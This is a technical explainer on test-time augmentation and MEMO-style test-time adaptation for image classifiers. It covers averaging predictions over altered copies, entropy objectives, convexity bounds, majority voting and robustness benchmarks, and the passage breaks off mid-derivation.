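# Test-time augmentation: what averaging predictions over altered copies of one input adds

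## The question and the predictions being compared

Test-time augmentation is a machine learning technique that averages a trained model's predictions over several altered copies of one input. It is most common in image classification, where the copies may be crops, mirror images or recoloured versions of the test image. AlexNet, the image classifier that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published in 2012, averaged its predictions over ten patches of each image. The technique requires one pass through the model per copy, but no labels or retraining. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, describes it as routine in medical imaging and in winning competition entries.

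Test-time adaptation goes further than averaging by using unlabelled test data, sometimes the same altered copies, to change the model's weights or internal statistics before it makes a prediction. The extra computation is justified only if it improves on plain averaging. The two questions are therefore when an average over copies beats a single prediction on the original image, and how much adaptation adds to the average.

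### Averaging over copies

An image classifier computes one number per class for each image, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one,

p(y = k | x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

and the classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability. During training, engineers commonly show the model cropped and flipped versions of each image under an unchanged label, so that it learns to disregard such changes. The lesson does not always hold at test time. Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, point out that a model may lose these invariances under distribution shift, that is, when the test data differ from the training data. Two copies of one photograph can then receive different answers.

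Let a_1, …, a_B be B random alterations that ought to leave the correct label of image x unchanged. The averaged prediction, which some papers call the marginal prediction, is

p̄(y | x) = (1/B) Σ_i p(y | a_i(x)).

The model's weights don't change. The readout is the input or inputs used to produce the final answer. It is either the original image or the altered copies, whose predictions are averaged.

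Published methods vary this formula slightly. Some average the logits before applying the softmax, as in the "Mean" baseline of *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues, 2020). Others give each copy one vote. These rules can lead to different predictions. *StableTTA* (Li, Cheng and Gu, 2026) constructs three sets of logits for which averaging logits selects the first class, averaging probabilities the second and voting the third. The choice may matter little in practice. Medeiros got similar accuracy on medical images with averaging, voting and a confidence-weighted average.

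Whether the average includes the original input can matter more. *AMAuT* (2025), a paper on audio classification, averages the original recording with two time-shifted copies. The formula above and Medeiros's main experiments leave the original out. In Medeiros's follow-up on images of colorectal tissue, adding the original to a single altered copy reduced a small convolutional network's accuracy loss from 37.0 percentage points to 8.6. The benefit faded from about ten copies upwards because the original then made up only a small part of the average. Another variation, view selection, discards some copies before averaging and usually keeps those on which the model is most confident.

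### Five predictions for one image

Asking whether averaging helps beyond the augmentation itself involves several comparisons, because each image has at least five relevant predictions.

| Prediction | Model | Readout |
|---|---|---|
| Single-pass prediction | original | original image |
| One-copy prediction | original | one random copy |
| Averaged prediction | original | average over copies |
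| Adapted prediction | adapted | original image |
| Adapted average | adapted | average over copies |

The difference in accuracy between the one-copy prediction and the single-pass prediction is the effect of altering the input. One would expect a loss, since a crop can cut away the object and a rotation can produce an image unlike anything in the training set. The difference between the averaged prediction and the one-copy prediction is the effect of averaging. Anyone deciding whether to use test-time augmentation needs the sum of these two effects, which is the difference in accuracy between the averaged prediction and the single-pass prediction. Even if averaging helps a great deal, this sum is negative when altering the input loses more accuracy than averaging gains.

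In Medeiros's experiments, ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, classified 87.0% of the original colorectal tissue images correctly. When a single altered copy replaced the original, accuracy fell by about 43 points. Averaging predictions over fifty altered copies brought accuracy to 55.4%, which recovered about 11 of the lost points but was still 31.6 points below the accuracy on the originals. The study's curves show the largest loss at one copy and a partial recovery as more are added, which contradicts Medeiros's statement that the damage grows steadily with the number of copies. The images measured only 28 by 28 pixels and the networks had trained on unaltered images, so a loss this large is unlikely for networks trained with crops and flips and tested on large photographs.

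The change in accuracy from averaging is the share of predictions it corrects minus the share it makes wrong. Shanmugam and colleagues counted changes in individual predictions and found that averaging makes some correct ones wrong even when overall accuracy rises.

Adaptation adds two more comparisons. Comparing the adapted prediction with the single-pass prediction measures the effect of adaptation when the answer comes from the original image. Comparing the adapted average with the averaged prediction measures its effect when the answer comes from the copies. Both comparisons keep the readout fixed and change only the model.

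Papers often compare methods that differ in more than one way. MEMO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, takes one gradient step on the copies of a single image, predicts on the original image and then resets the model. Zhang and colleagues compare its accuracy with that of the averaged prediction. The two methods differ in both their weights and their readout (the original image or an average over copies), so a gain could come from either. If altering the input lowers accuracy, a method that predicts on the original image has an advantage unrelated to its gradient step. Zhang and colleagues mention this difference in readout, yet they also take MEMO's lead over averaging as a sign that adaptation "plays a crucial role". Supporting that conclusion would also require the accuracy of the adapted model's averaged prediction, which they do not report. Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026), in *What Entropy-Based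 View Selection Cannot See*, use a stricter design in which they vary one stage of a method at a time and reuse identical copies and an identical readout for the rest.

### Two meanings of "TTA"

"TTA" stands for test-time augmentation in some papers and test-time adaptation in others. Shanmugam and colleagues use it for averaging predictions over altered copies of an input. Yu, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, use it for adjusting a pretrained model on unlabelled test data, and list MEMO among the TTA methods. Zhang and colleagues, who invented MEMO, use "TTA" for the averaging baseline that MEMO is meant to beat. *StableTTA* uses both senses, with adaptation in the title and augmentation in much of the text. *AMAuT* avoids the clash by writing "TTAu" for augmentation.

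The terms can still be ambiguous even when spelled out. Sukumar and Thayasiyam discuss ZERO and ADTE, two methods from the adaptation literature that tune no parameters and only select and combine copies. By the definitions above, both are forms of test-time augmentation with view selection.

### Entropy and batch normalisation

Many methods in this area rely on entropy, a measure of how widely a probability distribution spreads over the classes:

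H(p) = −Σ_y p(y) log p(y).

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Suppose a model classifies images as cat or dog, and it predicts probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) for one copy of an image and (0.1, 0.9) for another. Each prediction has an entropy of about 0.33, using natural logarithms. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), which has an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two classes. If the model had predicted (0.9, 0.1) for both copies, the average would also be (0.9, 0.1), with an entropy of 0.33.

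MEMO's gradient step is meant to lower the marginal entropy, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Marginal entropy is low only when the copies receive the same confident answer. The mean of the separate entropies is 0.33 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the copies agree. Neither measure uses the correct label, so if the image shows a dog and both copies receive (0.9, 0.1), marginal entropy is low even though the answer is wrong.

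Many image networks use batch normalisation to keep their internal values, called activations, on a common scale. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) explain in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* that each batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean from its activations and rescales them by their spread. During training, the layer computes both statistics from the current batch of images. At test time, it uses stored values that summarise the whole training set. If the test images are blurred or noisy, the stored values no longer match the actual mean and spread, so later layers receive activations on a scale they were not trained on.

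One remedy, single-image batch-norm adjustment, mixes the stored statistics with those of the test image, weighted N/(N+1) and 1/(N+1) respectively, and takes no gradient step. With N = 16, the value Zhang and colleagues adopted from Schneider and colleagues, the stored statistics keep about 94% of the weight.

This component complicates the comparisons because altered copies may not match the stored statistics. Medeiros attributes much of the accuracy loss on medical images to this mismatch, but the evidence is mixed. When ten copies and the original were averaged, re-estimating the statistics from altered inputs cut ResNet-18's loss on blood-cell images from 7.2 points to 1.3, but the same correction increased the loss on colorectal images.

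MEMO also complicates the comparison, because Zhang and colleagues combine it by default with the single-image adjustment on networks with batch normalisation, but use the unmodified model for their averaging baseline. On these networks, MEMO and the averaged prediction therefore differ in weights, normalisation statistics and readout. On their CIFAR-10 network, only the weights and readout differ, because it uses group normalisation, which stores no training statistics.

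### Where the copies come from

Random crops and horizontal flips are the most common source of copies, but "random crop" covers very different operations. Sukumar and Thayasiyam used crops that contained anything from 8% to 100% of the image's area and were then enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. With 64 such crops per image, some contain only background. Medeiros's crops always contained at least 80% of the area. Shanmugam and colleagues instead built 30 fixed copies from two flips, five crop positions and three degrees of zoom, the strongest of which enlarges the image by only 10%. The expected harm from altering the input clearly differs across these three set-ups.

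Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced another way to make copies in *AugMix* (2019). They designed it for training, together with a loss that rewards consistent predictions, and Zhang and colleagues adopted its image operations for use at test time. To make one copy, the program runs the original image through three separate chains of one to three random operations, such as rotation, translation or posterising (reducing the number of colour levels). It blends the three results with random weights, then blends that mixture with the original in a random proportion. At the default setting, the original contributes half of the final copy on average, which keeps the copy from differing too much from it.

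AugMix leaves out operations that resemble the corruptions in the standard robustness tests, including changes in contrast and brightness, added noise, and blur. If it included them, good results on those tests might only reflect practice with the same distortions. Zhang and colleagues used 32 AugMix copies per image for their CIFAR-10 network and 64 for their ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet.

### The test sets and mean corruption error

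CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new test set, CIFAR-10.1, by collecting about 2,000 images and repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. The shift between the two test sets is slight, but common networks that scored about 93% on the old one scored about 85% on the new one.

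ImageNet is far larger, with roughly 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and it has several test sets for distribution shift. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 synthetic corruptions to the validation images, each at five severities. The four groups of corruptions are noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts such as heavy JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 images of paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes.

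ImageNet-A holds 7,500 unmodified photographs, also from 200 classes, that Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) chose in *Natural Adversarial Examples* because classifiers fail on them. They ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each candidate image and discarded the image if any crop received the correct label or if either network gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. This filter removed many of the images that ResNet-50 networks could have classified correctly by averaging over crops, so a small gain from crop averaging on ImageNet-A is weak evidence of how much it helps these networks on other images. The filter should affect other architectures less.

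Results on ImageNet-C usually come as mean corruption error, or mCE. For each corruption c one adds up the model's error rates E over the five severities s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE_c = Σ_s E(model, c, s) / Σ_s E(AlexNet, c, s).

The mCE is the mean of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and Hendrycks and Dietterich measured 76.7 for ResNet-50. Schneider and colleagues report a plain accuracy of 39.2% for the same model, which is an error rate of 60.8%, so a one-point change in mCE is not a change of one percentage point in accuracy. Papers on CIFAR-10-C generally report the average error rate without dividing by AlexNet's error rates.

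Papers also differ in which corruption severities they include. Yu and colleagues tested only the most severe level of ImageNet-C, where a standard ResNet-50 reached 18.2% accuracy, less than half of what Schneider and colleagues measured across all five levels.

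## Theory: what averaging guarantees and what it does not

For common loss functions, the loss of the averaged prediction is no higher than the average loss of the predictions on the individual copies. This guarantee extends to a comparison with the prediction on the original image only under an assumption about the alterations, and even then it doesn't cover accuracy.

### The convexity bound

A loss function scores a prediction against the correct answer, and lower scores are better. If the model gives the correct class a probability of p, log loss is −log p, which is zero when p is one and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Squared error, in its simplest form, is (1 − p)². Let p_i be the probability that the model gives the correct class on copy i, and let p̄ be the mean of p_1, …, p_B.

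Both functions are convex, which means that a straight line joining two points on the graph never passes below the graph. For any convex function, the value at an average is at most the average of the values, a result called Jensen's inequality. For log loss this gives

−log p̄ ≤ (1/B) Σ_i (−log p_i).

For squared error, expanding the squares gives the exact size of the gap:

(1 − p̄)² = (1/B) Σ_i (1 − p_i)² − (1/B) Σ_i (p_i − p̄)².

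The last term is the variance of the copies' predictions. It is never negative, and it is zero when the model gives every copy the same prediction, in which case averaging changes nothing. On either measure, using the average is at least as good as using the prediction for one randomly chosen copy.

Kimura (2021), in *Understanding Test-Time Augmentation*, proves the squared-error result and calls the variance term "ambiguity". The introduction describes the result as a bound by "the average error of an original model", but the proof compares the averaged prediction's error with the mean error over the individual copies. Although the proof assumes that the original is one of the inputs, the original's error is only one term in that mean, so the result doesn't guarantee that averaging does at least as well as predicting from the original alone.

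### A cat that averaging turns into a dog

Suppose a model has to classify an image of a cat as either cat or dog. It gives cat a probability of 0.55 on the original and 0.60, 0.60 and 0.05 on three altered copies. The last copy might be a crop that cuts off the head.

| Prediction | Probability of cat | Log loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.55 | 0.598 | cat |
| Copy 1 | 0.60 | 0.511 | cat |
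| Copy 2 | 0.60 | 0.511 | cat |
| Copy 3 | 0.05 | 2.996 | dog |
| Average over copies | 0.417 | 0.875 | dog |

The mean log loss over the three copies is 1.339, so the averaged prediction satisfies the bound by a wide margin. Its loss is still higher than that of the prediction on the original, and it is wrong even though the predictions on the original and two of the three copies were right.

The change in loss has the same two parts as the change in accuracy:

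loss(p̄) − loss(original) = [mean loss over copies − loss(original)] − [mean loss over copies − loss(p̄)].

The first bracket is how much altering the image worsens the predictions, 0.741 in this example. The second is how much averaging improves them, 0.464. Convexity guarantees only that the second bracket isn't negative, and here it is about 0.28 smaller than the first.

The bound also fails for the error rate. The error is zero for a right answer and one for a wrong answer, so it jumps at the decision threshold and is not convex. One of the three copies was wrong, so their mean error is one third, but the averaged prediction is also wrong, so its error is one. The same can happen with more copies. If the probability of cat is 0.51 on 49 copies and zero on a fiftieth, the average is 0.4998 and the answer is dog, even though 98% of the copies were right.

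### When the guarantee covers the original image

The guarantee extends to the original if altered images, together with their labels, have the same distribution as unaltered ones. An altered image is then as typical a test case as any other, so the model's expected loss on it is the same. Writing E for the expectation over test images and random alterations,

E loss(p̄(x)) ≤ E loss(p(a(x))) = E loss(p(x)).

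The inequality is the convexity bound, and the equality is the invariance condition.

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, prove a general version of this result for groups, which are sets of transformations that one can chain together and undo, such as all rotations of an image. The paper is mainly about augmentation during training, but its central lemma holds for any function of the data, including a trained classifier's output. Averaging a function over the group leaves its mean unchanged and lowers its variance by the average variance of its output across transformed versions of one input. Averaging also cannot raise the expected value of any convex function of the output. The result above for log loss is the case where the output is the probability of the correct class and the convex function is −log.

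The condition applies to the data, and the model doesn't have to be invariant. A perfectly invariant model would gain nothing from averaging because its predictions on the copies would all be the same. Chen and colleagues also show that the results for the mean and variance hold for a finite set of transformations, and recommend choosing ones whose outputs "vary a lot".

Averaging can lower accuracy even when it makes predictions exactly invariant. Suppose a photograph and its mirror image are equally likely to appear in a two-class test set, and the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.55 on one and 0.30 on the other. Without averaging, the model gets one of the two right, and its mean log loss is 0.901. Averaging gives the correct class a probability of 0.425 for either version, which reduces the log loss to 0.856 but makes both answers wrong.

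Chen and colleagues also cover alterations that meet the condition only approximately. The expected loss then changes by the convexity gain, plus or minus an error term. This term is the steepness of the loss function times the distance between the distribution of the model's outputs on original inputs and the distribution of its outputs on altered ones. The distance is the smallest average amount that the outputs in one distribution would have to move to match the other. For squared error, the steepness is at most 2. Log loss gets steeper without limit as the predicted probability approaches zero, so the bound is useless unless the model's probabilities stay away from zero.

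### Mirror images, crops and colour changes

Horizontal mirroring probably comes closest to meeting the condition. Most animals and objects face left about as often as right in photographs. Mirroring discards no pixels, and doing it twice restores the original. Exceptions include images of text, road signs that point to one side, and chest X-rays, where the heart normally appears on the same side.

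Chen and colleagues simulated a simplified form of this symmetry with 100-dimensional random vectors whose distribution is the same read forwards or backwards. Averaging each vector with its reverse roughly halved the mean squared error of their estimate of the mean. A classifier is unlikely to gain as much. The noise at opposite ends of the simulated vectors was independent, but an image and its mirror image contain the same pixels and pass through the same network, so their errors will usually be more alike.

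Crops are less likely to meet the condition. Cropping often cuts off the edges of objects, and enlarging the crop to full size makes them bigger than they usually are in the test set. It can also change which label fits best. Shanmugam and colleagues found that averaging over crops and zooms favours smaller or off-centre objects in ImageNet. The prediction for a picture labelled "palace" became "dome", and predictions for pictures containing objects from two classes, such as a piano and a trombone, could switch from one to the other. Zooming also removes size as a clue, and size matters for telling a leatherback turtle from a terrapin.

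The effect also depends on the class, because the same alteration can remove the evidence for one class but not for another. In a dataset of 102 kinds of flowers, averaging helped roses most, probably because a crop still shows the texture of the petals. It did the most harm to bougainvilleas, whose distinctive white stamens some crops leave out.

Colour changes raise the same two problems. A strong shift can produce colours that are rare in real photographs, and colour may distinguish two species of flower or two types of stained cell. A small change in brightness is safer, since cameras and lighting already produce similar variation.

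The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A model trained on random crops may do at least as well on crops as on whole images, and averaging then lowers the expected loss even though crops and whole images look different.

### Variance, bias and the number of copies

Using more copies reduces only the part of the error that comes from chance in drawing them. For a given image, let μ be the mean probability of the correct class over all the alterations that the procedure might draw, and let σ² be the variance of that probability. With B independently drawn copies, the expected squared error is

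E(1 − p̄)² = (1 − μ)² + σ²/B.

As the number of copies B grows, the variance term σ²/B shrinks towards zero, but the squared bias (1 − μ)² stays the same. *RiSE* (2026), a paper on locating forged regions in images, applies the same reasoning to each pixel. The average approaches its expected value at a rate of 1/√B, so halving the typical random deviation takes four times as many copies.

Suppose the three copies in the cat example are the only possible ones and are equally likely. One random copy then has an expected squared error of 0.41. Averaging more copies lowers this to 0.34 at best, which is still above the original's squared error of 0.20. According to Medeiros, bias of this kind is why the recovery in the medical-image results was only partial.

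An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. In *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, Mattei and Garreau (2023) prove that adding a member never increases the expected loss if the members are interchangeable and the loss is convex. The error rate, however, can increase. If the members are independent and some regularity conditions hold, the error rate on an image eventually keeps falling as the ensemble grows if an infinitely large ensemble would predict correctly, and keeps rising if it would be wrong. These results also apply to test-time augmentation, because randomly drawn copies of a fixed image are independent in the required sense.

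They illustrated this with a network that distinguishes melanomas from benign skin lesions. Every ensemble member received the same image, but dropout randomly switched off different parts of the network for each one. Log loss fell steadily as the ensemble grew. Accuracy over the whole test set showed no clear trend, because it rose on images where the limiting prediction was correct and fell on the rest.

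Kimura examines the same limit through the correlation between errors on different copies. If the errors average zero over the data and are uncorrelated between copies, the squared error of the average over B copies is 1/B of the copies' mean squared error. Sixty-four copies would then remove over 98% of the squared error. For randomly drawn copies, however, this assumption holds only if the bias is zero on practically every image, meaning that the average prediction over all possible copies is exactly right.

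In practice the correlation is high because, as Kimura points out, the same model makes every prediction. If the error on each copy has mean zero and mean square s, and the errors on any two copies have correlation ρ, the squared error of the average is

s(ρ + (1 − ρ)/B).

With ρ = 0.9, 64 copies reduce the error by just under 10%, and no number of copies could reduce it by more than 10%. Some copies may be worth dropping. In Kimura's simulations with randomly generated errors, removing a copy from the average left the error the same or lower in about 38% of trials at a correlation of 0.33 and about 49% at 0.99.

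Kimura also derives the weights that minimise the expected squared error of a weighted average. If the original is among the inputs, the best weighted average has an expected squared error no higher than the original's, because giving the original all the weight is one of the options. This guarantee holds without the invariance condition, but calculating the weights requires labelled data because they depend on how the errors on different copies vary together. When those errors are highly correlated, the calculation becomes unstable because it requires inverting a matrix that is close to having no inverse.

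### Majority votes

A majority vote would have classified the cat correctly, because it does not depend on how confident the model was about the third copy. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023) explain in *When are ensembles really effective?* why a vote's error rate never exceeds twice the voters' mean error rate. A vote can be wrong only on images where at least half the voters are wrong, and the share of such images is at most twice that mean.

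A majority vote can be wrong at most twice as often as the average copy, and it can come close to that limit. Suppose that on 30% of the images, 51 of 101 copies predict the same wrong class and the other 50 are right, and that every copy is right on the remaining images. The mean error rate of the copies is about 15%, but the vote's error rate is 30%.

Theisen and colleagues rule out such cases with a condition they call competence. If W is the share of voters that are wrong on a random image, competence requires

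P(t ≤ W < 1/2) ≥ P(1/2 ≤ W ≤ 1 − t)

for every t between 0 and 1/2. Roughly, narrow correct majorities must be at least as common as narrow wrong ones, and the same must hold as the range of margins widens. The vote's error rate is then no higher than the voters' mean. The improvement is also no larger than the rate at which two randomly chosen voters disagree. This implies that a network trained to ignore flips and crops has little to gain from voting over them, since its answers will rarely differ. The condition held in all of the paper's tests, but the voters there were different models, such as separately trained networks or decision trees, and not copies of one image.

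The mean error over copies is still the wrong benchmark for deciding whether to use test-time augmentation. Bai, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?*, make the comparison with the original directly for a two-class problem in which the original and one copy each cast a vote. In terms of error rates, their formula for the change in loss becomes

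(e_A − e)/2 − d/4,

where e is the error rate on originals, e_A the error rate on copies and d the rate at which the two answers differ. Bai and colleagues conclude that diversity improves the result.

That benefit arises because the formula counts each disagreement as a quarter of an error. Settling the tie by coin toss produces half an error on average, so the term in d disappears and the error rate is (e + e_A)/2. Two votes then beat the original only if the model is more accurate on the copies than on the originals. A majority needs at least three votes to correct individual mistakes.

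### The jury-theorem argument

In *Frustratingly Easy Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, Farina, Franchi and colleagues (2024) argue that the averaged prediction has a lower error rate than the single-pass prediction. This is part of their case for ZERO, a method that keeps the copies with the most confident predictions and counts one vote from each. They tested the argument on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names.

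The argument relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority decisions. If N jurors each err independently with probability ε, the majority errs with probability

Σ_{k > N/2} C(N, k) ε^k (1 − ε)^(N−k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors from N. For odd N and ε below one half, this falls as N grows. With ε = 0.3, it is about 16% for five jurors and under 2% for 25.

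Farina and colleagues replace the jurors with one classifier's answers on N independent images of the same class. They then liken N copies of one image to this case, arguing that the copies depend on each other only through the original. But that dependence invalidates the conclusion. Once the image is fixed, the votes from randomly drawn copies are independent, though their chance of error depends on the image. Suppose there are two classes, every copy is right on half the images, and each copy has a 60% chance of being wrong on the other half. As the number of votes grows, the error rate approaches 50%, because voting makes a wrong answer nearly certain on every difficult image. Applying the theorem to the mean error rate of 30% would wrongly predict almost perfect accuracy.

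The theorem also assumes two classes, where beating random guessing means an error rate below one half. CLIP misclassified more than half the images in ImageNet-A and in ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings. At such error rates, the formula predicts that voting raises the error rate further. When there are many classes, voting can still help because the wrong votes may be split among them, but the formula doesn't model this.

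The empirical check has the same weakness as the argument. Farina and colleagues averaged CLIP's predictions over all the images of each class and compared the error of that average with the mean error on the separate images. The average did better on all five datasets. Different photographs of the same class vary in background, lighting and pose, so many of the model's mistakes on them are unrelated and tend to cancel out. Crops of one photograph share most of what made it difficult. The check also groups images by their correct labels, which are unavailable at test time. It therefore shows that averaging works over different photographs of one class, but not whether it works over copies of one photograph. Farina and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the copies are "partially related". ZERO's benchmark results are separate evidence.

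An appendix offers another proof, for any loss that satisfies the triangle inequality. That condition is too weak, because the error rate satisfies it but violates the claimed bound in the cat example. The steps work for losses that measure the length of the difference between the prediction and the correct answer, but the last step treats the expected loss on copies as equal to the expected loss on originals, which assumes the invariance condition without stating it.

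In the paper's own measurements, this equality fails in both directions. On ImageNet, CLIP was slightly more accurate on the most confident tenth of 64 crops and flips than on the original images. On satellite images, its accuracy was 42.01% for the originals and 35.21% for the selected copies.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing defends a classifier against small changes to an image that are meant to fool it. It also takes a vote over altered copies, made by adding random noise to the pixels. If one class wins by a clear margin, no change to the image below a calculable size can alter the winner. In practice, the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability, because a program can sample only a limited number of noisy copies.

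The method guarantees that an answer is stable, even if it is wrong. If the model labels most noisy copies of a cat image "dog", the method certifies "dog" as the stable answer. The invariance condition for guaranteeing lower loss also fails because, as Chen and colleagues note, adding noise always changes the distribution of images at least slightly.

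## Theory: what a gradient step on the copies can change

MEMO computes the same average as test-time augmentation, but then updates the model's weights to lower the average's entropy. This update can change the answer on the original image, but theory and experiments suggest that it changes the averaged answer little.

### The MEMO algorithm

For each test image x, Zhang and colleagues start from the trained weights θ and proceed as follows:

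1. Draw B random alterations and apply each to x.
2. Run the model on the B copies and average its probabilities to get p̄.
3. Compute the marginal entropy, H(p̄).
4. Take one gradient step on all the weights. With plain gradient descent this is θ′ = θ − η ∇_θ H(p̄), where the learning rate η sets the size of the step.
5. Run the adapted model on the original image and answer with the most probable class.
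6. Restore θ before the next image.

Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.005 for their CIFAR-10 network and 0.00025 for ResNet-50. They chose these settings on four corruptions that the benchmarks reserve for validation. Skipping the update whenever the marginal entropy was below half its maximum gave slightly worse results. With 64 copies on a ResNet-50, averaging took about 0.77 seconds per image and MEMO about 0.97. Their program made the copies one after another, which took most of that time.

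The reset in step 6 matters because a model that gives every image the same label with full confidence has a marginal entropy of zero. When Zhang and colleagues let the updates accumulate in preliminary experiments, MEMO tended towards this useless solution. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar collapse in test-time prompt tuning. That method applies MEMO's objective to CLIP but changes only the vectors that encode the opening words of the text prompt, such as "a photo of a". Without resets, accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%.

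### Agreement and confidence

Zhang and colleagues model their objective on augmentation during training, which trains a model to give the same confident answer for every altered version of an image. MEMO is meant to supply a similar signal at test time without the label. After the step, predictions should agree across copies and be confident even on heavily altered ones, because every copy has the same correct label.

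The argument for making predictions more confident also assumes that the true boundaries between classes run through regions with few images. If so, an uncertain prediction suggests that the model has put a boundary in the wrong place. This is a reason to move the boundary away from the image, but it doesn't determine which side of the boundary the image belongs on.

Although Zhang and colleagues write that their objective cannot easily be separated into agreement and confidence, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, give an exact decomposition:

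H(p̄) = (1/B) Σ_i H(p_i) + (1/B) Σ_i KL(p_i ‖ p̄).

Here p_i is the prediction for copy i, and KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_y p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The first term is the mean entropy of the copies' predictions, and the second measures how much those predictions disagree. For two copies with predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6), the mean entropy is 0.499 and the disagreement is 0.148, which add up to the marginal entropy of 0.647.

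Zhang and colleagues tried replacing marginal entropy with mean entropy, which rewards confidence but not agreement between copies. Results on six test sets changed by at most 0.6 points. They were slightly worse on four, the same on one and slightly better on one, though the paper gives no error bars. Most of MEMO's benefit therefore seems to be available without explicitly rewarding agreement.

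A second experiment was supposed to test the effect of agreement without rewarding confidence. It minimised the cross-entropy between each pair of copies, which Zhang and colleagues say doesn't encourage confident predictions. But the cross-entropy of p_i and p_j equals H(p_i) + KL(p_i ‖ p_j), so minimising it also rewards confidence through the entropy term H(p_i). The experiment therefore compares two ways of penalising disagreement and doesn't isolate the effect of agreement.

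Making the copies' predictions agree can also do harm when their average is wrong. Sheng and colleagues studied images that an attacker had slightly altered to fool the model. The model may be confidently wrong about such an image, which distorts the average, and the disagreement term then pulls the predictions for the other copies towards the wrong class. They removed that term and minimised only the mean entropy. They expected this to make little difference on clean images, because their method first selects the most confident copies, which usually agree.

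### How the step pushes each copy

Sukumar and Thayasiyam derive the gradient of marginal entropy with respect to the logits. Let z_jc be the logit of class c on copy j, and p_jc the corresponding probability. The negative gradient, which gives the direction of the push on each logit, is

−∂H(p̄)/∂z_jc = (1/B) Σ_k p_jc p_jk log(p̄_c / p̄_k).

The formula follows from the chain rule. As z_jc increases, p_jk changes at the rate p_jc(1 − p_jc) if k = c and −p_jc p_jk otherwise. The entropy changes with p̄_k at the rate −(log p̄_k + 1), and the 1 cancels because the probabilities always sum to one.

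Each term in the sum compares class c with another class k. The logarithm is positive if c has the higher average probability, and its sign sets the direction of the term's contribution. The product p_jc p_jk scales that contribution, and is large only if the model gives both classes a substantial probability on copy j.

If the predictions on two copies are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6), their average is (0.65, 0.35) and log(0.65/0.35) is 0.619. The push towards class 1 is ½ × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.619 = 0.028 on the first copy and ½ × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.619 = 0.074 on the second. The push is stronger on the second copy, whose top class differs from the average's.

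Mean entropy pushes it the other way. The gradient of mean entropy has the same form, but with the copy's own probabilities in place of the averages inside the logarithm. Kang and Guo (2026) prove in *CAMA* that lowering a prediction's entropy raises the logit of its top class the most.

| Copy | Prediction | Push towards class 1 from marginal entropy | Push towards class 1 from mean entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
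| First | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.028 | 0.099 |
| Second | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.074 | −0.049 |

The two objectives may still have similar effects, because all the copies pass through the same weights. If a change in the weights moved both copies' logits equally, only the sum of the pushes would matter. Both sums are towards class 1, at 0.102 for marginal entropy and 0.050 for mean entropy. This may be why replacing one objective with the other changed MEMO's results so little.

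A copy on which the model is completely certain contributes nothing to the gradient, because every product p_jc p_jk is zero. If the model is certain of cat on one copy and of dog on the other, the gradient is zero even though the marginal entropy is at its maximum. MEMO uses all the copies, while prompt tuning usually keeps only the most confident tenth. Sukumar and Thayasiyam point out that these most confident copies contribute least to the update.

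The size of the update also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights. Zhang and colleagues used plain gradient descent for their ResNet models, so a small gradient leads to a small step. For a vision transformer they used AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for each weight. If the program resets AdamW's record of past gradients for every image, the first step depends almost entirely on the sign of each component of the gradient. The update is then about as large when the predictions for the copies nearly agree as when they conflict. In prompt tuning, Sukumar and Thayasiyam measured a step of length 0.226, roughly a quarter of the length of one of the word vectors it was changing.

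### Entropy can fall while disagreement rises

With two classes, the gradient pushes the prediction for every copy towards the average's top class, or is zero if the model is certain. With three or more classes, it can instead increase the probability of a class that only one copy supports.

Suppose the model's probabilities for cat, dog and fox are (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) on each of two copies and (0.05, 0.60, 0.35) on a third. The average is (0.617, 0.233, 0.150), so cat is the top class. On the third copy, the pushes are 0.018 for cat, 0.021 for dog and −0.039 for fox. Dog gets the largest upward push because the model was undecided mainly between dog and fox on this copy, and dog has the higher average probability of the two. If each logit on all three copies changes by its push, the third copy's probability of dog rises from 0.600 to 0.613. Marginal entropy falls from 0.922 to 0.916, but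 the disagreement term rises from 0.385 to 0.390.

Sukumar and Thayasiyam give the general condition. Let b be a class that the model prefers on copy j but that is not the top class of the average. The step pushes the copy further towards b exactly when

Σ_{c≠b} p_jc log(p̄_c / p̄_b) < 0.

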